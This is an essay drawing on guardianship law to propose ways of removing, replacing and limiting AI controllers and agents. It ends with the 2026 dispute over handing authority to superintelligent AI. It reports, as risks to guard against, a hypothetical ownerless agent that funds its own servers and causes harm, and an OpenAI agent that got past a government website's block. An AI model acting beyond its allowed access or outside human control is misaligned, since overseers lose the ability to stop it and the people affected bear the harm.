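| Records | Bills, medical history, past accountings | Past decisions, open cases and complaints |
| Access | Keys and bank details | Passwords and the permissions that users gave |
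| The old holder's exit | Notice to the bank that Karen's authority has ended | New passwords, and evidence that the old controller kept no copy |

The last row is the hardest because a model is a set of files, so a developer could hand it over and keep a copy. Karen, by contrast, no longer has Ruth's savings once she hands them over. A monitor can change the passwords within hours, but it may never be sure that no copy of the model remains.

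One solution is for an independent body to hold the instructions and records from the start, as a monitor should anyway for its audits. Giving that body the model as well is riskier, because each extra copy is another that a thief could steal. With the most powerful models, it may be safer to leave the model where it is and put different people in charge of the building that houses it.

Access is easier to plan for. A bank may keep following Karen's instructions until someone tells it to stop, but an AI agent's permissions could expire every month unless the controller was still in good standing with the regulator.

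The successor should not automatically inherit every user's passwords, because people who trusted Meta with their accounts have not agreed to trust someone else. A temporary operator could continue urgent tasks, such as rent payments and repeat prescriptions, and let each user decide about the rest. Washington's six-month limit for a temporary guardian would be a sensible maximum for the operator's term.

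Sometimes the best replacement for an AI is a person. A benefits office could go back to human caseworkers if its AI system proved unfair, but only if it had kept some. An office that had dismissed them all might leave a bad system running because it had no one to take over. Before a government lets an AI run a service, it should have to show that it can run the service without one.

### When the owner is gone

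Some AI agents could end up with no controller to remove. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner dies. A court would find nobody to hold responsible for such a system, which the paper calls "ownerless".

Leibo and colleagues draw on maritime law to suggest how courts could deal with an AI agent that has no owner. A ship's owner may be far away or hidden behind a chain of companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it if the owner does not pay. They suggest that courts could similarly seize an ownerless agent's money or "arrest" its software. They would give the agent a limited legal status for this purpose, whether or not it was conscious. The agent would also need some kind of registered identity so that a court could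 find it.

This could work well for compensating a victim. It is less useful to people who relied on the agent, because seizure interrupts its service yet again. Crews have sometimes been stuck for months aboard ships that a court had arrested. Software is also harder to hold than a ship, because copies may be running elsewhere. And a controller could create an ownerless agent on purpose, so that liability fell on the agent, with its small bank balance, instead of on the controller.

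If Ruth's guardian dies, she isn't left ownerless in this sense, because the court has her file and can appoint someone else. The same could be true of an AI agent if the company hosting it had to record an owner and a named successor, and pause the agent if neither responded. That would prevent most cases of ownerless agents with less effort than creating a new kind of legal person.

### When the controller is the state

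Voters can remove a government, but an election is a clumsy way to take one AI out of its control. The government that ran Robodebt won two elections while the scheme was operating. Only a minority of people received the scheme's bills, and voters had many other reasons to vote as they did. Court cases stopped the scheme, and a new government, elected in 2022, set up the royal commission that exposed how it had happened.

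Courts and legislatures can act between elections. A court can declare an AI system unlawful, and a legislature can refuse to fund it. Both powers restrict the use of the AI without removing the minister, which is often enough. If officials keep using the system under another name, the legislature may have to remove whoever is responsible.

Succession is also different here because the next government normally inherits the model, the records and the access to citizens' data, whether or not it can be trusted with them. An outgoing government might also delete records that would embarrass it, so copies should go to an independent archive as the AI makes its decisions. Because a system that obeys one particular person would be dangerous during a handover, it should take orders from whoever lawfully holds an office, and a defeated president's passwords should stop working on the day the successor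 takes over.

### Would easy removal make things worse?

Relatives fight over guardianships, sometimes for the inheritance. Ruth's nephew could accuse Karen of theft every few months in the hope that she would give up. If Karen won each time, California's rule on costs would not stop her from asking to charge Ruth for the defence. AI companies have rivals with even more to gain from such accusations. A government could also use a power of removal to retaliate against a company. A federal court in California found that the American government had used a supply chain label to retaliate against Anthropic, and a minister with the power to dismiss AI executives could have removed the company's leaders.

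Frequent removals would do damage even if the people behind them had good motives. Ruth would have to get used to one stranger after another. An AI company that expected to lose its leaders at any time might avoid long safety projects, and its engineers might leave.

These are good reasons to make permanent removal difficult, but weaker reasons to restrict a short suspension. Washington's law treats the two differently. A temporary substitute must leave after six months, and a judge can refuse to hear the same accusation twice in that time. Similarly, a regulator that suspended an AI controller could have a few weeks to persuade a court, and the controller would return automatically if it failed to do so.

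Who chooses the successor matters even more. Ruth's nephew has less reason to invent a theft if he knows the court will appoint someone else, although in many families the relative who complains is also the best person to take over. A judge who knows the family can appoint that relative anyway. There is less reason to allow such exceptions for AI. A company that asks a regulator to remove its rival should not receive the rival's users, and a government that removes a developer for disobedience should not choose the next one.

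## Would it be safer to grant less power in the first place?

If Karen could pay only Ruth's regular bills, she could do much less harm if a judge hesitated for a few weeks before removing her. A court can limit a guardian's powers like this from the first day, and most state laws favour it. In practice, though, most orders give the guardian every power available.

### The least restrictive arrangement that works

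The rule that a court should choose the least restrictive arrangement that works comes from psychiatry. In 1966 a federal appeals court applied it to people confined in mental hospitals, on the principle that the state shouldn't lock someone up if a milder measure would keep them safe. Reformers argued that guardianship takes away similar freedoms. Kohn and English (2022), in *Protective Orders and Limited Guardianships*, trace the first limited guardianship law to Idaho in 1976 and count more than forty states with one by 1987. (Both authors helped to draft the uniform act of 2017, so they are not neutral about its merits.)

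Under that act, a judge should move down this table only as far as Ruth's needs require.

| Arrangement | What Karen could do | What Ruth would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Supported decision-making | Explain a bill or a treatment and help Ruth choose | Every decision |
| Protective arrangement | Carry out one act that the court has approved | Every other decision |
| Limited guardianship | Make the decisions named in the order | Every decision the order leaves out |
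| Full guardianship | Make every decision the law lets a guardian make | A few rights, such as challenging the guardianship |

A supported decision-making agreement needs no judge, as Washington Law Help's *Adult guardianship, conservatorship, and other protective arrangements* explains. The Kansas Judicial Council gives selling a house and admitting someone to a nursing home as examples of protective arrangements. If Ruth's only problem were a house she could no longer manage, the court could approve its sale without giving Karen any lasting power.

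The judge has to go by what Ruth needs now. Kohn and English point out that a judge isn't allowed to grant extra powers on the grounds that her dementia will probably get worse.

Courts can also limit what a conservator does with particular property. Suppose the judge puts $200,000 of Ruth's $240,000 in a blocked account, which the bank will open only on a court order. Karen would control the other $40,000 and the $30,000 pension, so she could steal at most $70,000 in the first year instead of $270,000. Utah's formula counts only property the conservator controls without supervision, so the bond would also fall by $200,000 and cost Ruth less.

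The uniform act also requires a conservator to get the court's specific approval before selling the person's home. This gives Ruth a chance to object while she still has a home to go back to. The requirement would not protect her furniture or photographs, which Karen could throw out without asking anyone.

Expiry dates are less common. An emergency guardian in Washington serves for 60 days, but an ordinary guardianship usually lasts until someone persuades a court to end it, and few courts hold regular hearings on whether to continue it. If the order expired, Karen would have to show that Ruth still needed a guardian. German courts must decide at least every seven years whether to extend a guardianship. Kohn and English suggest that some orders end when a particular event happens. For example, when a school wants someone to sign for a disabled student who has turned 18, the court could appoint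 a guardian for school decisions only, until the student leaves the school.

### How often courts use limited orders

Kohn and English report that a 2014 survey of 4,000 files in ten Iowa counties found that only 1 percent of adult guardianships and 2 percent of adult conservatorships were limited. In Washington, D.C., at least 84 percent of the guardianships that courts granted for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities from 2015 to 2017 were full and permanent. More than 90 percent of the guardianships that Disability Rights Maine examined were full, according to The Maine Monitor. Nobody yet knows the national share, according to the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, but most of the guardianships counted in these three places were full.

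The Iowa survey casts doubt on one explanation, that courts mainly see people who can't make any decisions for themselves. Intellectual disability was the reason for 62 percent of appointments, and Alzheimer's disease or other dementia for only 10 percent. Kohn and English argue that even people with significant intellectual disabilities can usually make at least some decisions with support.

A better explanation is that full orders are easier to request. In most states, a petitioner can ask for every power at once, but must list each power separately to ask for fewer. The uniform act tries to reverse this by requiring petitioners who want a full order to explain why a limited one would not be enough. This requirement may not achieve much by itself. Lanier (2019), in *Understanding the Gap Between Law and Practice*, found that 37 percent of state laws either preferred limited orders or required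 this kind of explanation, with no apparent effect on how many limited orders courts made. She suggests that courts may not have the resources to check whether petitioners have complied.

A court can still narrow a guardianship after granting it. Disability Rights Maine (2023) describes a woman it calls Lucy, whose guardians withheld the card she used to buy food. Her lawyer filed a grievance, and the court limited the guardianship.

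These figures don't show whether guardians with fewer powers abuse people less often. A limited order reduces what a dishonest guardian can steal, but a guardian with power over medical treatment alone could still misuse do-not-resuscitate orders, as Rebecca Fierle allegedly did.

### What supported decision-making achieves

Advocates of supported decision-making hope it will replace many guardianships, but there is little evidence that it has. Washington recognised it in a 2019 law, yet the National Resource Center for Supported Decision-Making's *Washington* page reports no known court decision there that refused or ended a guardianship because of it. Such decisions might exist without being published, and a family that makes an agreement and never goes to court leaves no record.

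Maine judges must rule out supported decision-making before they appoint a guardian, but some aren't sure how to apply it, according to The Maine Monitor's *The decision that can last a lifetime*. Judge William Avantaggio has made supported decision-making part of a few limited guardianships.

Evaluations of pilot schemes generally report that people gained confidence and made more of their own decisions. But the pilots have been small, and the participants were mostly volunteers with intellectual disabilities who had supporters they trusted. The results are weak evidence about how such a scheme would work for an 81-year-old with dementia whose only possible supporter wants her house.

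A dishonest supporter is less dangerous than a dishonest guardian in one way, because Ruth would still have to sign the cheque. But nobody would send a court visitor to see her or ask the supporter for an accounting. If Ruth signed whatever Karen put in front of her, a dishonest supporter would be almost as dangerous as a dishonest guardian.

### Should guardianship end altogether?

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Governments must provide the support disabled people need to exercise that capacity, with safeguards that respect their rights, will and preferences. The article doesn't mention guardianship.

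In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention decided that Article 12 requires governments to abolish substitute decision-making, in which one person decides for another, and replace it with support. Under that reading, governments could not keep guardianship even as a last resort. Australia and Canada had declared when they joined that they understood the article to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances. The United States signed the convention in 2009 but never ratified it, so it does not bind American courts.

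The best argument for abolition is that milder reforms have had decades to work. Legislatures told judges to prefer limited orders, but judges in Iowa still used them for only about one person in a hundred. As long as full guardianship is available, a busy court will probably choose it. Abolitionists also object that courts apply tests of capacity mainly to disabled people. A man who gambles away his house can still sign contracts, while a woman with Down's syndrome may lose that right even if she has never made a bad bargain. Even an honest guardian takes decisions away from the person. The Prindle Institute's *Conservatorships and the Problem of Possessing People* quotes the law professor Robert Dinerstein, who compares guardianship that works as intended to "a kind of 'civil death'".

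Abolitionists answer that many people who cannot speak still show what they want by smiling, turning away or refusing food, and that someone who knows them well can learn to read these signs. If real effort fails to reveal a person's wishes, the committee would have supporters use what is known of the person's life to form the best interpretation of their will and preferences, and act on that rather than on what others think is good for them.

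Defenders of guardianship can point to a man who arrives at a hospital unconscious, with no papers and no family. He may need months of treatment and then somewhere to live. Nobody knows his preferences, so whoever interprets them is making the decision. If the law calls that person a supporter, the man may lose the protection of the court order, reports and bond that come with a guardian. Following a clear wish can also be disastrous. R., the man in Maine who wanted to join a woman he had never met, could say exactly what he wanted, but doing it might have cost him his inheritance.

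Families also object to campaigns against all guardianship. Kim Humphrey's adult son Dan has autism and needs several people's help to get through the day. If someone claims that nobody needs a guardian, she asked in Hogan's *Six takeaways from the Monitor's guardianship investigation*, "well then, is he nobody?" She fears that these campaigns will cause people like him to lose services and money.

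Peru tried to reconcile the two positions. In 2018 it abolished guardianship for most disabled adults, but it lets a judge appoint a supporter for someone who cannot express their will at all. That supporter will sometimes have to make decisions much as a guardian would. Some substitute decision-making seems unavoidable for these few people, and it is safer to acknowledge this so that a court keeps supervising the supporter. The abolitionists are right that the decision should follow what the person would have wanted. They also have a strong case that many of the people in the Iowa files did not need a full guardian.

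### Two hundred and seventy-five people, one guardian

Limiting the power granted in each order does not limit how many orders one guardian can hold. In its 2025 data for Florida, OPPAGA could identify the professional guardian in only 56 percent of active cases, because the database was missing registration numbers. Those cases involved 345 guardians, and 71 percent of them had ten cases or fewer. But 25 guardians had more than 30 cases each, and together they were responsible for nearly 1,500 people, or 40 percent of the protected people in those cases. One of the 25 had 275 cases.

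The National Guardianship Association, a professional body, recommends visiting each person at least once a month. For 275 people that means 3,300 visits a year, or about 13 every working day. Florida requires one visit a quarter, which works out to between four and five a day, and lets the guardian's staff make them.

The *2024 Florida Statutes* (State of Florida, 2024) require public guardians to have one professional for every 40 people, though a state office can change the ratio after consulting the local public guardian and the chief judge. At that ratio, an office with 275 clients would need seven professionals. Private guardians have no such ratio and no cap. OPPAGA's figures don't include how many staff the guardian with 275 cases employed, so the care may have been better than you would expect from the caseload. But more staff wouldn't reduce the damage a dishonest guardian could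 do.

No single caseload limit would suit every guardian, since one client may need a weekly visit and another a monthly bill paid. New Hampshire still counts professional guardians as available for new cases only if they have fewer than 35 clients, and Ohio courts give extra oversight to guardians with ten or more. Ohio's approach would suit AI better than a cap. Limiting a shopping agent to 35 users wouldn't make sense, but a regulator could require more frequent audits as the number of users grew. The regulator could also limit how many kinds of power one company holds over the same person. If one company paid Ruth's bills, reviewed her medical claims and scored her credit, she would find it hard to challenge the company about any of them.

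### An agent that pays Norma's bills

Each limit on a guardian suggests a rule for AI agents.

| Limit on a guardian | Rule for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| A limited order names the guardian's decisions | The user names the agent's tasks, and it may do nothing else |
| A bank holds savings in a blocked account | A bank enforces a spending cap |
| A court must approve the sale of a home | Someone else must approve any act that is hard to undo |
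| An emergency appointment lasts 60 days | Permission expires unless the user renews it |
| The person can ask a court to end the guardianship | The user can withdraw permission at once, without giving a reason |

Lanier invents a 78-year-old woman called Norma, who lives alone and has let her bills pile up. The phone company has cut her off. Her niece finds the unpaid bills and helps her write the cheques, but Norma wants her niece to stay out of her business. A young man Norma met at a local diner has offered to take over paying her bills.

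Norma might accept an AI agent more readily than a guardian, and the agent would probably be safer than the young man. The Washington State Legislature counts appropriate technological assistance as a less restrictive alternative to guardianship.

Suppose Norma has $30,000 in savings and bills of about $360 a month. On the first of each month her bank moves $450 into a separate account, the only one the agent can use. The bank lets the agent pay only the four companies that supply her electricity, water, phone and insurance. In a hot July the bills rise to $430, and the agent pays them as usual. In August they reach $520, which the agent can't cover, so it asks Norma to add $70. If she hasn't answered within three days, it tells her niece, as Norma agreed when she set it up.

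In September the young man persuades Norma to ask the agent to pay him $600 for some chores. He isn't on the list, and Norma has agreed that her niece must approve anyone new, so the agent won't pay him until the niece approves. Norma can still write him a cheque, because it is her money and nobody has found her incapable of managing it.

The permission Norma gave the agent lasts six months. If a criminal took over the agent on the first day, got past the bank's list of payees and took every dollar that reached the account, she would lose $2,700, compared with $30,000 if the agent had access to her savings. She would probably notice well before the six months were up, because her phone would go dead again.

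At the end of the six months, the agent shows Norma what it has paid and asks whether she wants it to continue. If she doesn't reply or no longer understands the question, it must not renew its own permission. But stopping at once could leave her without electricity, so it keeps paying the same four bills for another 30 days while her niece finds other help. If Norma tells it to stop, it stops that day and sends her a list of what is due.

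The bank should enforce the cap and the list, because a limit written into the agent's instructions works only if the agent obeys them and the company doesn't change them. One of OpenAI's agents downloaded data from a government website that had at first blocked it. A court that doubts Karen likewise asks the bank to block the savings account instead of relying on her promise not to touch it.

These limits would not stop the agent from recommending an overpriced insurance policy under the cap, so Norma would still need someone to check whether the agent's maker earned a commission.

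### Handing decisions to superintelligent AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about a far larger grant of power. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. People who hold this view argue that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if the cars prove safer than human drivers.

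Mills linked the view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a New York Times interview that February, he had said that people would want AI to take over "life-critical" decisions. She also reported that he thought people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that handing governance to AI would be "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, on which he had mixed views. He also said that society may want limits on AI that builds its own successors. Axios stood by its report (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

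Two rivals had already opposed a handover without naming Anthropic. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month OpenAI's Sam Altman said that curing cancer but losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products.

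All three executives therefore reject a handover in public. Observers disagree about how much these statements mean. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, said in a lecture that the industry has a "silent consensus" that AI will take charge, based on a belief that this is inevitable, not that it is good (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks Amodei's denial matches his earlier statements and calls the Axios framing uncharitable, since people already delegate some decisions to AI. But he thinks none of the companies has a workable alternative,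 short of not building superintelligent AI.

Good limits on AI wouldn't depend on what Amodei privately believes, which outsiders can't establish. His distinction between governing society and completing a task is useful, and resembles the difference between full and limited guardianship. But "life-critical" decisions are a whole category, and a guardian with power over them could refuse resuscitation. Small tasks can also add up. A government might let AI calculate benefits, then investigate fraud, then hear the appeals. Even with good evidence for each step, it could reach a point where no official understood the system well enough to overrule it. Each new task should therefore require a separate decision that considers the powers the AI already has.

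Guardianship law also doesn't put people in charge of others just because they make better decisions. A judge can't appoint Karen as Ruth's guardian because Karen is much better with money. The Prindle Institute likewise argues that, for adults in general, being wiser than someone does not entitle you to run their life. Driving is a harder case because bad drivers can kill other people. That could justify requiring everyone to use self-driving cars on public roads, but not letting an AI decide where people may go.

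### When narrow powers get in the way

Limits can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Suppose Ruth's roof leaks and the repair costs $15,000 more than Karen is allowed to spend. Karen has to hire a lawyer and wait three weeks for a court order releasing the money, while the roof keeps leaking. As Ruth's dementia gets worse, Karen may have to return to court several times for powers that a full order would have given her at the start, and Ruth would probably pay for each hearing. Court cases over capacity can be very expensive even for someone who is well. Lyons (2026), in *Lawmaker told court her mom had dementia in family property battle*, reports that AnaMaria Ávila Bugarin, a 76-year-old Californian, ran up tens of thousands of dollars in bills to show that she did not need a conservator after her daughter claimed she could not look after herself.

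This is a good argument against badly designed limits. The judge could let Karen withdraw up to $15,000 a year from the blocked account for urgent repairs, provided she justifies the spending afterwards with invoices. Karen might misuse that allowance, but Ruth would lose far less than if Karen controlled all the savings. Prior approval is most useful for acts that are hard to reverse, such as selling the house.

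Narrow powers should be less inconvenient with AI, because Norma can add a payee in a minute without a hearing. But a company could just as easily ask her every day for access to her savings until she agreed. And if an agent asked her to confirm every payment, she would learn to press "yes" without reading. The agent should ask her to confirm only unusual or irreversible acts, and if she refuses a request for more access, it should not ask again unless she brings it up.

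Limiting AI's power does the most harm where AI could save lives. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei wrote that giving AI more freedom in tasks such as drug design and driving "will save a lot of lives" in many cases. Suppose an AI diagnoses one cancer better than doctors do. A regulator could approve it for that cancer in 20 hospitals for a year, with a doctor able to overrule it, and extend the approval if patients did better. Some patients elsewhere might die that year because their hospitals could not use it. The regulator should estimate how many when setting the trial's length, and end the trial early if the benefit is clear.
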